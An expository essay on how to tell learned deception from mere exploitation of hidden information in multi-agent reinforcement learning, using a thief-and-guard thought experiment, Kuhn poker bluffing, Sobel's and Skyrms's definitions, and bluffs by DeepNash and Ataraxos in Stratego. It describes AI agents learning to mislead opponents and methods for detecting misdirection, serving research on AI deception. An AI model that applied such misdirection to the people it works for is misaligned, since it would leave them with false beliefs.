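# Telling learned deception from the exploitation of hidden information in multi-agent reinforcement learning

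## Hidden information and three explanations of misleading behaviour

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each receives a numerical reward for its actions and shifts towards those that bring more of it. When no agent can see everything, some start to behave in ways that look like deceit. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, mentions poker programs that mislead their opponents. It also mentions AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II and showed troops in one place while preparing its real attack in another. Reward for winning can produce such tricks without any programmer writing them in. But it can also produce moves that only look like tricks, and a recording of the game may not be enough to distinguish the two.

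### Agents that see part of the state

The basic vocabulary comes from single-agent reinforcement learning. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the positions of all the pieces on a board. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in each state. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numerical parameters to increase the total reward over time.

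A second learner complicates this. As Chelărescu (2021) explains in *Deception in Social Learning*, the environment is no longer stationary from the first agent's point of view, because it includes the other agent's policy, which keeps changing. The best policy for one agent now depends on the others' policies.

The general model for such situations is the partially observable Markov game, in which each agent acts on its own incomplete observations of a shared state. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define it by eight components:

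$$G = \left(N,\; S,\; \{A_i\}_{i \in N},\; \{O_i\}_{i \in N},\; P,\; \{R_i\}_{i \in N},\; \rho,\; \gamma\right).$$

Here $N$ is the set of agents, $S$ is the set of possible states, and $A_i$ and $O_i$ are the actions and observations available to agent $i$. $P$ gives the probability of each next state after all agents have acted, $R_i$ is agent $i$'s reward function, and $\rho$ gives the probability of each starting state. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In each round, every agent $i$ receives its observation and uses its policy $\pi_i$ to choose an action. All the actions take effect together, the state changes, and each agent receives a reward $r_{i,t}$. Training pushes agent $i$ towards the policy with the highest expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}$. Go has no hidden information, but in Texas Hold'em players cannot see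 their opponents' cards, so they can deceive each other about what they hold.

In this version of the model, a policy depends only on the current observation, which is not enough for an agent that needs to remember earlier ones. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) instead lets each policy depend on the agent's whole history of observations, actions and rewards.

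Many such agents learn by self-play, that is, against copies or earlier versions of themselves. One natural resting point for the process is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone:

$$u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i,$$

where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s expected payoff and $\pi_{-i}^*$ stands for everyone else's policies. Outside two-player games of pure competition, an equilibrium promises an agent nothing about how it will fare if a differently trained opponent sits down in place of the old one.

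### What an action gives away

An agent that cannot see the state can still hold a belief about it. *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines this belief as the probability of each state given the agent's own history of observations and actions. Those observations include other agents' moves, which carry information because agents tend to act on what they know.

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a learning method on this fact for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand but their own. Write $f$ for what the acting agent privately knows and $u$ for the action it takes. Leaving out the public information that everyone shares, the observer's belief changes by Bayes' rule:

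$$P(f \mid u) = \frac{P(u \mid f)\,P(f)}{P(u)}.$$

Here $P(f)$ is the observer's belief before the action, and $P(u \mid f)$ is the acting agent's policy. The update therefore depends on what that agent would have done with different private information. In Hanabi, this reasoning left 40% less uncertainty about the hidden cards than the literal content of the hints did.

Suppose that a guard (the receiver) is watching a thief (the sender) who is equally likely to leave a room by the left or the right door. Thieves bound for the left door step left first 90% of the time, and thieves bound for the right door do so 10% of the time. When the guard sees a step to the left, it should put the chance of the left door at 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. If right-bound thieves start stepping left 60% of the time, the chance falls to 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. If they do it 90% of the time, the step carries no information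 and the chance is 0.5. A guard that knows the current policy will sometimes be wrong, but its beliefs are right on average. If the rate has risen to 60% and the guard still assumes 10%, it will believe 0.9 when the evidence supports only 0.6.

A sender's policy can harm a receiver even when the receiver knows that policy. *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (Guan, Maity and Tsiotras, 2025) models an Attacker crossing a grid towards a goal while a Defender watches its path and then places one barrier. The Attacker plans with one of two private maps, one coarse near the goal and the other coarse near the start, and for each map a particular barrier hampers the Attacker most. In the paper's solution, the Defender knows the Attacker's strategy and applies Bayes' rule, yet the Attacker does better by randomising its path than by taking the best path for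 its map, which would reveal the map. It hides its map only when hiding improves its result. The paper describes this as misleading the Defender, though "blurring" is at least as good a word, because the Defender becomes less sure of the truth rather than steadily convinced of something false. The strategies were computed by optimisation, so the result shows that concealment can help the Attacker but not that a learning agent will discover it.

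A trained receiver's network need not implement Bayes' rule, so some researchers define the receiver's belief as the state it acts as if it had observed.

### The ordinary definition of deception

On the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A person can deceive without words, as in Kant's example of someone who packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief. A person can also deceive by telling the truth. A traveller going to Pinsk can tell a distrustful companion that he is going there, so that the companion will conclude that he is going to Minsk. The definition requires that the other person actually end up with a false belief, and that the deceiver intend this.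 If a woman announces a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and her friend turns up expecting C. S. Lewis, many philosophers would say that she misled him but did not deceive him.

Philosophers disagree about whether hiding information counts as deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count preventing a true belief as a kind of deception, as when someone removes a section of the newspaper so that another person never reads about an earthquake. Others reply that this only keeps the person ignorant, and that not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from thinking it is Riga.

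The definition is hard to apply to a trained network because it depends on what the sender intended and believed. A network consists of parameters, and training adjusts them to make whatever actions tended to precede reward more likely. The adjustment is the same whether the reward came because another agent formed a false belief or for some unrelated reason. Unlike a language model, an agent moving around a grid writes out no reasoning for researchers to inspect, though Chen and colleagues consider it uncertain whether even a language model's written reasoning amounts to real intention.

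One response is to define deception without reference to intention. Chen and colleagues call a signal deceptive if the receiver's action actually or potentially benefits the sender, the action is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and that belief does not match the sender's own. The last condition still requires somebody to establish what the sender believes. Another response keeps intention and makes it testable, by asking whether the sender would still choose its policy if the receiver's response were guaranteed anyway.

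### By-product, exploitation and misdirection

It is easier to ask how a piece of behaviour came to earn reward. For behaviour that misleads there are three rival answers.

The misleading behaviour may be a by-product, a pattern that looks like a signal although training never reinforced it for any effect on a receiver. For example, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained agents whose messages predicted their own next actions (positive signalling) but made almost no difference to what the other agent did (little or no positive listening).

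Misleading behaviour may exploit partial observability, earning reward because the receiver cannot see something. The receiver stays ignorant but acquires no new false belief. Philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone ignorant, for example by hiding a newspaper from them, counts as deception.

The misleading behaviour may also be misdirection, which increases the agent's reward because it moves the receiver's belief or action away from what the truth would support. This comes closest to deception in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't settle whether anything in the network should be called an intention.

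The example of the thief and the guard shows how hard these explanations are to tell apart. The thief has learned to get out of a room, with a reward for leaving uncaught and a small penalty for every step. In one recording, it steps left in full view of the guard, then turns and leaves by the right-hand door. Three features of the room could each explain the step left. A crate stands between the thief and the right-hand door, and the shorter way around it starts on the left. An unlit strip of floor also starts one step to the left and runs behind the crate to the same door. Finally, there is a left-hand door, which the guard may rush to cover if the thief seems to be heading for it.

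The thief's step may go round an obstacle, lead into shadow, or draw the guard left. The recorded positions and the reward are the same under all three explanations. Learning that the guard did move left would not help much, because a guard can misread a step that the thief would have taken in an empty room, and a guard that has lost sight of the thief may walk to the last place it saw the thief. Replaying the recording more carefully cannot show which explanation is right, because they differ only over what would have happened in a different room.

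That means changing the room, starting by removing the crate. With the crate in place, the thief would step left to get around it even if the guard were blind.

| If the step was learned because it... | No crate | No crate, guard blindfolded | No crate, strip lit |
|---|---|---|---|
| goes round the crate (by-product) | straight to the right door | straight to the right door | straight to the right door |
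| leads into shadow (exploitation) | steps left | straight to the right door | straight to the right door |
| draws the guard left (misdirection) | steps left | straight to the right door | steps left |

Blindfolding the guard shows that the step depended on the guard's sight, but this is true of both hiding and feinting, so the lamp is needed to tell them apart. The table also covers only pure cases, and a real step might have been reinforced for more than one of these reasons.

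The table applies to a thief that has learned to respond to each change or is retrained in the altered room. A trained thief that has never encountered a blindfolded guard may still step left because nothing in its training discouraged it, and an observer could then mistake a learned feint for a by-product. Retraining with a blind guard can give a different result from blindfolding the guard after training, because the first tests whether the thief needed a sighted guard to learn the step, and the second tests whether the trained thief's behaviour depends on the guard's sight.

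Researchers who infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour have run into the same obstacle. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a small maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that a square y on the way has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it when that doesn't require a detour. The agent behaves the same way in both cases until someone moves the walls. In their simulations on 10-by-10 mazes, where the best square was worth 10 points, the most accurate method restricted to a single maze had an error above 5 on its worst square. They also proved that an experimenter free to choose any environment can recover the rewards to any desired precision, up to the choice of scale and a constant, in a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically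 with the number of states. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for experts who share a reward but face different dynamics. Varying the environment also helps in the thief's case, although there the reward is known and the open question is how the step earns it.

### A new guard

Changing the guard can help distinguish the three explanations. A guard that sees in the dark will catch a thief that relied on shadow, but may still fall for a feint. A guard that has learned to ignore first steps will catch a thief that relied on a feint, but will do no better than before against one that hides. If the thief took the step only to get round the crate, it will do so whatever the guard, and will mislead a guard only by chance. Better lighting is therefore a countermeasure to hiding, while training the guard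 to ignore first steps is a countermeasure to feints.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that even a complete record of an agent's past behaviour can be too little to predict what it will do under new conditions. Their example is a medical program that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies. They construct two internal models of the world that agree exactly on everything seen in training. Then a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one value. Under the first model, treatment 1 now scores 0.8 on average and treatment 0 scores 0.2. Under the second, treatment 0 scores 0.8 and treatment 1 scores 0.4. An observer with unlimited records from before the second drug could not tell which treatment the program would now choose. Replacing the guard is a similar change. When the new condition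 was already common in training, an observer can still sometimes rule out certain choices. Predictions are therefore fairly safe if the new guard is much like the old ones, but not if it is unusual.

Researchers also study this problem as goal misgeneralisation, where an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces it to proxy goals, which lead to nearly the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but very different behaviour in some new ones. For example, "step left when a guard is present" could be a proxy for "send the guard to the wrong door". Better feedback does not necessarily remove the ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a system trained only on correct labels may learn to give either correct labels or the labels the human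 engineer would give, and that both policies are optimal in training.

Variety in training helps. The minimax-regret method concentrates training on the situations in which an agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. Its idealised form provably prevents this kind of failure, though in experiments the method only reduced the failures. For prediction, the closest large-scale equivalent of changing the room is *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tested agents from more than 100 training pipelines in over 250 unfamiliar environments each. A thief trained against only one guard would need similar testing, against guards that are blind, sharp-eyed or hard to fool, before anyone could say with much confidence what its step to the left was for.

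## Bluffing in poker and Stratego

A recording of the thief shows one choice, and observers have to guess the rest of its policy. Small poker games avoid this problem because mathematicians can calculate the best policies exactly, along with what each player should believe after every bet. A player bluffs by betting on a weak hand in the hope that an opponent with a stronger one will fold. Programs that learn poker only from wins and losses also learn to bluff, and theorists disagree about whether this is deception.

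### Kuhn poker

In 1950 Harold Kuhn described a version of poker small enough to solve by hand. The deck is a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put one chip into the pot and take one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player to act, here called the sender, either checks (bets nothing) or bets one more chip. If the sender bets, the other player, the receiver, can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the chip, and then the higher card wins. If the sender checks, the receiver can check too or bet one chip. If both check, the higher card wins the two chips in the pot. If the receiver bets, the sender must call or fold.

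No equilibrium exists in which both players always do the same thing with the same card, so they have to randomise. The sender has a family of equilibrium policies, one for each value of a number $a$ between 0 and 1/3, while the receiver has only one.

| Card held | Sender's first move | Sender who checked and now faces a bet | Receiver facing a bet | Receiver after a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
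| Jack | bets with probability $a$ | folds | folds | bets with probability 1/3 |
| Queen | checks | calls with probability $a + 1/3$ | calls with probability 1/3 | checks |
| King | bets with probability $3a$ | calls | calls | bets |

Suppose that the receiver holds the Queen and sees a bet. Before the bet, the sender was equally likely to hold the Jack or the King. For any $a$ above 0, Bayes' rule now gives

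$$P(\text{Jack} \mid \text{bet}) = \frac{\tfrac12 a}{\tfrac12 a + \tfrac12 \cdot 3a} = \frac14.$$

Folding costs the receiver one chip. Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two the rest of the time, an average loss of one chip, so the receiver is indifferent between folding and calling.

The receiver calls with a Queen one time in three, which in turn makes the sender indifferent between checking and betting a Jack. Checking always loses one chip. Betting loses two chips to a King, but against a Queen it wins one chip two times in three and loses two chips the third time, so it breaks even on average. Since Kings and Queens are equally likely, betting also loses one chip on average.

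Against a receiver that plays its equilibrium policy, the bluff earns nothing extra. The sender loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average whatever the value of $a$, even at $a = 0$, where it never opens with a bet. Bluffs matter because they stop the receiver from inferring from a bet that the sender holds the King. If the sender bet only with the King, a receiver with the Queen should always fold, and the bet would never win more than the one chip the receiver had already put in the pot.

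The receiver's beliefs are correct on average, since a quarter of the bets it faces while holding the Queen do come from Jacks. But whenever the sender does hold the Jack, the bet lowers the probability this receiver assigns to the Jack from 1/2 to 1/4. A receiver with the King can be certain that the bet comes from a Jack, because the sender never opens with a bet on the Queen. When the sender bets with the Jack, it cannot tell whether it is misleading a receiver with the Queen or revealing its card to a receiver with the King.

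### Learning to bluff from payoffs alone

A program can learn to bluff without containing anything that stands for an opponent's belief. One standard approach is to minimise regret, the difference between what a player earned and what it would have earned by always taking the single best action in hindsight. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

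$$R_T = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( v_t(a) - \pi_t \cdot v_t \right),$$

where $v_t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have been worth in round $t$, and $\pi_t \cdot v_t$ is what the player's actual mixture of actions was worth. An algorithm called regret matching plays each action in proportion to the positive regret that has built up for it. Counterfactual regret minimisation applies this separately at every decision in the game, treating situations that the player cannot distinguish as one.

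If the sender checks every Jack, and the receiver folds every Queen and calls with every King, the sender loses one chip on each Jack. Betting the Jack would lose two chips half the time and win one chip half the time, for an average loss of half a chip. Regret for not betting therefore grows by half a chip per Jack, and the sender begins to bluff. Once more than a quarter of the bets that a Queen faces come from Jacks, calling beats folding, so the receiver begins to call with Queens. Bluffing then loses more chips on average, and the sender bluffs less.

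The rates may keep shifting in response to each other, but in two-player zero-sum games like this one, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average policies of two regret minimisers approach the set of equilibria. The sender could end up at $a = 0$ and never open with a bluff. But in every equilibrium the receiver bets a Jack after a check one time in three, so at least one of the players learns to bluff. The University of Alberta's Cepheus program (2015) used a variant of this method in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a much larger game. It came so close to equilibrium that a perfect counter-strategy could win less than a thousandth of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets, per game.

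The running totals contain the information that Bayes' rule would use, because they depend on how often the opponent bets each card. But the program stores only its own regrets and action probabilities, and a fold adds to the totals in the same way whether it comes from a mistaken belief or from timidity. A bet on the Jack does better than a check only if receivers with the Queen fold often enough. This rules out the bluff being a by-product, but it doesn't show that the program represents the receiver's mistake.

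### Sobel's definitions

Joel Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019) separates lying from deception. In its model, the sender learns the true state $\theta$ and sends a message $m$, and the receiver sees only the message before acting. Some messages have an accepted meaning. The message $m_{\Theta_0}$ means that the state is in the set $\Theta_0$. A message is a lie if it has such a meaning and $\theta$ is not in $\Theta_0$, however the receiver reacts. A seller who exaggerates is therefore lying even if every buyer discounts the exaggeration and nobody is deceived. A poker player who bluffs need not be lying, because a bet has no fixed meaning in natural language.

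Deception depends on what the receiver believes afterwards. Let $\mu(\cdot \mid m)$ be the receiver's beliefs after message $m$. The message is deceptive, given $\theta$ and $\mu$, if there is another message $n$ with $\mu(\theta \mid n) > 0$, a number $p$ with $0 \le p < 1$, and a distribution $\rho$ with $\rho(\theta) = 0$, such that

$$\mu(\cdot \mid m) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho.$$

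In other words, a deceptive message leaves the receiver with a mixture of the belief that another message would have produced and a belief that rules out the truth. In Kuhn poker with $a = 1/6$, a receiver with the Queen should assign probability 5/8 to the sender having the Jack after a check, and 1/4 after a bet. Since 1/4 is 0.4 times 5/8, betting with the Jack meets the definition with $p = 0.4$ and a $\rho$ that is certain of the King. Sobel's basic model assumes that a message does not directly change the receiver's payoff, and a bet does change it by raising the stakes. However, the test for deception uses only beliefs.

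He also defines a stronger form. A message $m$ is strongly deceptive if some $n$ would have led to a different belief satisfying

$$\mu(\cdot \mid n) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid m) + (1-p)\,I(\cdot \mid \theta),$$

where $p$ is again below 1 and $I(\cdot \mid \theta)$ is certainty of the truth. Here the alternative message would have moved the receiver straight towards the truth. With only two possible states, as for a receiver holding the Queen, every deceptive message is also strongly deceptive.

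Sobel compares the receiver's beliefs after a message with those that another available message would have produced, not with what the receiver believed beforehand. Telling only part of the truth can therefore count as deceptive even if it leaves the receiver better informed. Like some philosophers, Sobel thus treats some concealment as deception. A receiver whose beliefs are the same after every message cannot be deceived, however wrong those beliefs are.

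Sobel defines a bluff as a deceptive action that is also a charade, meaning that the sender would have done better with a different action if the receiver had known the truth. Betting the Jack is a bluff because a receiver with the Queen who could see the Jack would call and win two chips, while the sender would have lost only one by checking. Checking a King to look weak is also deceptive, but it isn't a bluff in Kuhn poker, because a receiver who could see the King would lose one chip whether the sender checked or bet.

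Sobel holds that deception, unlike lying, requires the speaker to have "a model of how the audience interprets her behavior". The equation also requires such a model, $\mu$, but does not specify who supplies it. The regret minimiser's bluff is deceptive if a researcher can supply the model, but not if the program has to contain it, even though the bet, its frequency and its effect on the receiver are the same in both cases. Either reading is defensible, but a researcher who calls a learned policy deceptive needs to say which one applies.

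Sobel also says that mixed equilibria of zero-sum games are typically deceptive when the receiver observes the action of a sender with private information. In Kuhn poker, for example, the sender makes the same bet at different rates with different cards, so a sender who holds a card with which they make that bet less often could often have given the receiver more accurate beliefs by acting differently.

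### A bluff that every player expects

An obvious reply is that a bluff fools nobody if everybody expects it. Sobel discusses a version of this argument by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who regard deception as inducing false beliefs and exploiting them. They count a belief as false only if it is inconsistent with the receiver's prior information and the sender's actual strategy. No equilibrium belief is inconsistent in this way, so on their view equilibrium bluffing cannot be deception. The receiver with the Queen assigns probability 1/4 to the sender holding the Jack, which is what the evidence supports. Sobel accepts that a rational receiver is not deceived "on average".

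Kuhn poker gives this reply some further support. In equilibrium, the sender can bluff at any rate from 0 to 1/3 without changing either player's expected winnings. A receiver that knows the policy therefore does no worse over many hands against a sender that bluffs more within that range.

Still, the reply is about many hands, and deception normally happens to someone on a particular occasion. A shopkeeper may know that one banknote in a thousand is forged, but a customer who knowingly hands him a forged one still cheats him. However, the receiver in Kuhn poker never fully believes that the sender has the King. It becomes only 75% confident, which is a weaker effect than the false belief in the ordinary definition of deception. The bluff is misdirection either way, because when it works, it does so by moving the receiver away from what the truth would support. Whether it is also deception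 depends on whether the receiver's belief is judged against the sender's actual card or against the odds over many hands.

### Bluffs in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and tries to capture the other's Flag. A player can see where the enemy pieces stand but not what they are. When one piece moves onto another, both players see the two ranks and the weaker piece leaves the board. The Spy, the weakest piece that can move, can capture the highest piece, the 10, by attacking it. According to Perolat and colleagues, each player can arrange the pieces in about $10^{66}$ ways, far too many for a table of regrets.

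DeepMind's 2022 program for playing Stratego, DeepNash, trained a neural network by self-play with a method called Regularised Nash Dynamics. The method alters the game's reward to penalise departures from a reference policy. Learning settles on a stable policy for this altered game, that policy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In small two-player zero-sum games, the resulting policies provably converge to an equilibrium. DeepNash used no search and kept no explicit estimate of what the opponent's pieces were.

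Perolat and colleagues measured how often it won: 42 of 50 ranked matches against people on the Gravon website, and at least 97% of games against each of eight older programs. Their evidence of bluffing is of a different sort. It consists of three positions from games against people:

- DeepNash chased an 8 with an unidentified piece, as if it were the 10. The opponent brought up the Spy to capture it, but the piece was a Scout, which ranks only 2, and the Spy was lost.
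- DeepNash moved its unidentified 10, and the opponent attacked it with an 8, apparently taking it for something weaker.
- DeepNash brought a Scout close to the opponent's 10, where it could pass for a Spy. A few moves later this allowed DeepNash's 7 to capture a 5.

The paper warns that "deception" and "bluffing" are terms a human observer might naturally use. Only the moves and captures are recorded, so the opponents' beliefs are inferred from how they replied. The second example also has a simpler explanation. A 10 has good reason to advance whether or not anyone mistakes it for a weaker piece, so the misreading could be a by-product.

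The Scout's chase is harder to explain away, because a Scout that attacks an 8 is lost, so the chase makes sense only if the opponent cannot see the Scout's rank. To tell whether the chase is misdirection or merely exploits the hidden rank, a researcher would need to know how often DeepNash would make the same chase with a real 10. If it chased equally often with either piece, a chase would not change the odds between them, and DeepNash would only be exploiting the hidden rank. A chase by a Scout would be misdirection, like the bet on a Jack, if DeepNash chased more often with the 10, because each chase would then make the 10 seem more likely.

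*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Ataraxos, the strongest later system, against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. The paper also gives reasons to doubt DeepNash's results. Most strong players had left Gravon by 2022, and those who remained did not know they were facing a program. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

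Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos has a separate network that estimates the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it samples likely arrangements, plays out candidate moves in simulated games, and shifts its policy towards moves that turn out well. With this search, its rating was 2218 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from differences in rating. Its rating fell to 2148 when it estimated the pieces as if the opponent played at random, and to 2095 without search.

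A bluff acts on the opponent's beliefs, and estimating those is different from estimating the opponent's pieces. Ataraxos has only a crude estimate of those beliefs. Its inputs include the probabilities that the opponent would assign to Ataraxos's own pieces if every setup and move were random. These probabilities reflect the fact that a piece that has moved isn't a Bomb, but not that a piece chasing an 8 looks like a 10. Other inputs record which pieces have threatened or fled from which, so the network could learn to make subtler inferences.

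During search, Ataraxos simulates games in which the same network plays both sides, so it tests its moves against a stand-in for the opponent. This is closer to Sobel's model of the receiver than anything in a regret minimiser, although it predicts the receiver's actions rather than its beliefs.

Sokota and colleagues report players' impressions that Ataraxos's pieces are hard to read, and that it uses some bluffs less than people do and others that people consider far too risky. These impressions don't measure how often it bluffs, and its victories don't show how much the bluffs contributed. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* has recordings of all 20 games. The Ataraxos code is also public, so researchers could change the hidden piece in a position from these games and see how the move probabilities change. They can no longer run this test on DeepNash, whose code no longer works,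 according to what DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues.

### Opponents that learn from past play

In equilibrium, each player's beliefs match the other's policy. In practice, a receiver has to infer the sender's policy from the sender's past actions, and the sender can choose those actions to its own advantage. In an example Sobel takes from Ettinger and Jehiel, two players, Row and Column, play the following game twice. The numbers shown are the points Row wins from Column.

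| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays U | 5 | 3 |
| Row plays D | 0 | 7 |

Half of all Row players are rational, and the other half always play U. Both kinds play U in the first round, so Column should still believe that the chance of facing a rational player is 1/2. But Column does not distinguish between the two rounds and knows only that rational players choose U half of the time overall. It therefore assigns probability 2/3 to facing the kind that always plays U, and expects another U with probability 5/6. Column plays R because R is the better choice whenever that probability is above 7/9, and a rational Row switches to D and wins 7. With correct beliefs about Row's policy, Column would have expected U only half of the time and played L, and D would have won nothing. Column's belief is false even by the standard of Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, because it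 does not match how Row players behave.

In July 2026, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, proposed a measure of how much a sender can gain by shaping its record. Their receivers respond only to how often the sender has played each action in the past. One such receiver uses empirical risk minimisation: it picks whichever action would have scored best against the sender's record so far. The paper doesn't count bluffing in Kuhn poker as deception, on the grounds that randomising only makes a player unpredictable. Its standard of non-deceptive play is a fixed mixture of actions that the sender announces in advance. The deception bonus is the extra payoff, over $T$ rounds, from the best sequence of actions:

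$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar u(a_t, b_t) \;-\; T \cdot \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim a^*}\left[u(a', b^*)\right].$$

Here $u$ is the sender's payoff, $\bar u$ is its average over any randomness in the receiver's choice, and $b_t$ is the receiver's response to the record before round $t$. The best mixture to announce is $a^*$, and $b^*$ is the receiver's best response to it.

One of the paper's games resembles matching pennies, except that the receiver can sit out. The sender and receiver each choose heads or tails. The receiver wins a point from the sender if their choices match and loses a point to the sender if they don't. If the receiver sits out, it gets a tiny certain gain and the sender gets nothing. The sender can't earn anything by announcing the probabilities with which it will choose heads or tails, because the receiver sits out if they are even and can profit from any large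 enough bias.

Suppose the sender now alternates between heads and tails, starting with tails. After every odd-numbered round, the record contains one more tails than heads, so the receiver plays tails next, while the sender plays heads and wins a point. After every even-numbered round, the record is level and the receiver sits out. The sender therefore gains about one point every two rounds throughout the game. The pattern is obvious from the order of the moves, but this receiver only counts how many of each there have been.

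Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the bonus can be arbitrarily large if payoffs are unlimited. Some games have no bonus, such as those where one of the receiver's actions is best whatever the sender does. Taking the best available payoff in each round can be a poor way to collect the bonus, because the sender may have to accept a lower payoff now to set up a larger gain later. Planning such a sequence is hard in general. Against empirical risk minimisation, even getting within a constant factor of the best payoff is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in every game unless P equals NP. Exact planning is practical when the sender has few actions, or when the receiver has a short memory and the game is not too long.

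The paper estimates the typical size of the bonus from random games with payoffs between −1 and 1, using 500 games for each setting. The average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in games with unrelated payoffs, where it stayed low. It grew with the number of actions in zero-sum games, and roughly in proportion to the number of rounds in both kinds of game. The paper plots these averages but doesn't give the numbers. All the receivers used empirical risk minimisation, and a receiver that noticed patterns or suspected a trap could well give up less.

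The deception bonus and Sobel's definition can lead to opposite conclusions about the same player. Ataraxos used one fixed, randomised policy in all 20 games against Niemeijer, who won one. He could learn from earlier games and knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, but nobody told him what its policy was. By the standard of Ahmadi and colleagues' deception bonus, this is very close to non-deceptive play, however often Ataraxos bluffed. Sobel's definition concerns how one move changes the opponent's beliefs about one piece within a single game, and by that standard any of the games could have contained a lot of deception. Applying Sobel's definition requires knowing how often the policy makes a given move with each possible hidden piece, while the deception bonus requires a long series of games and knowledge of how the receiver learns.

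## False light signals in fireflies and evolved robots

Sobel holds that a deceiver needs a model of how its audience interprets its behaviour. Many animals that biologists call deceptive could hardly have one. *Firefly Femmes Fatales* (El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt, 2009) discusses a case that James Lloyd investigated, in which predatory female fireflies imitate the mating flashes of other species and eat the males that answer. To cover such cases, biologists and philosophers stopped requiring intention and called a misleading signal deceptive if it benefits the sender. Training by reward also makes behaviour that benefits the agent more frequent, so these definitions ought to suit learned policies better than the ordinary, intention-based one does. However, they differ on whether the firefly's signal is deceptive.

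### Signals and cues

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest model of communication, the sender-receiver game, in 1969. The sender observes which of several states the world is in and sends one of several signals. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each player's payoff depends on the state and the act but usually not on the signal, whereas a bet in Kuhn poker changes how much the players can win or lose. The sender-receiver game is in effect a partially observable Markov game that lasts for one exchange.

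The signals have no meaning to begin with. If both players gain whenever the receiver's act suits the state, evolution or learning tends to produce a convention that links each signal to a state. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, no convention lasts, because the sender does better by breaking any link the receiver has learned to use. When sending a signal doesn't itself reduce the sender's gain, deception can last only if the players' interests overlap partly, but enough for the receiver to benefit from listening.

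Receivers can also learn from behaviour that did not evolve to inform anyone. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, follow biologists in separating signals from cues. A signal is a trait or behaviour that selection has shaped to regulate what others learn. A cue gives information away inadvertently, as when a feeding bird shows other birds where the food is. Because receivers can respond to cues as well as signals, positive listening alone doesn't show that the sender's behaviour was reinforced for its effect on a listener.

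Cues can turn into signals. A small rodent crossing the forest floor at night makes noise that a bird of prey can follow. The rodent can't move silently, but selection can favour quieter movement, and the noise it still makes is then partly a result of how noise affects predators.

### Skyrms's definition

Brian Skyrms proposed the most influential definition in his book *Signals* (2010). Suppose that a sender sends signal $m$ in state $s$. The signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other:

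$$P(s \mid m) < P(s) \quad \text{or} \quad P(s' \mid m) > P(s') \ \text{for some } s' \neq s.$$

The signal is deceptive if, in addition, senders use it systematically and it benefits them and harms the receiver. Fallis and Lewis (2019) explain in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that Skyrms measures both the benefit and the harm against what would have happened if the receiver had known the true state. The probabilities need not be anyone's conscious beliefs, since Skyrms wants the theory to cover bacteria.

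One of his games has three equally likely states. In Fallis and Lewis's version of the story, the sender is a female animal of one of three types, and the receiver is a male who chooses where to mate. The female's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

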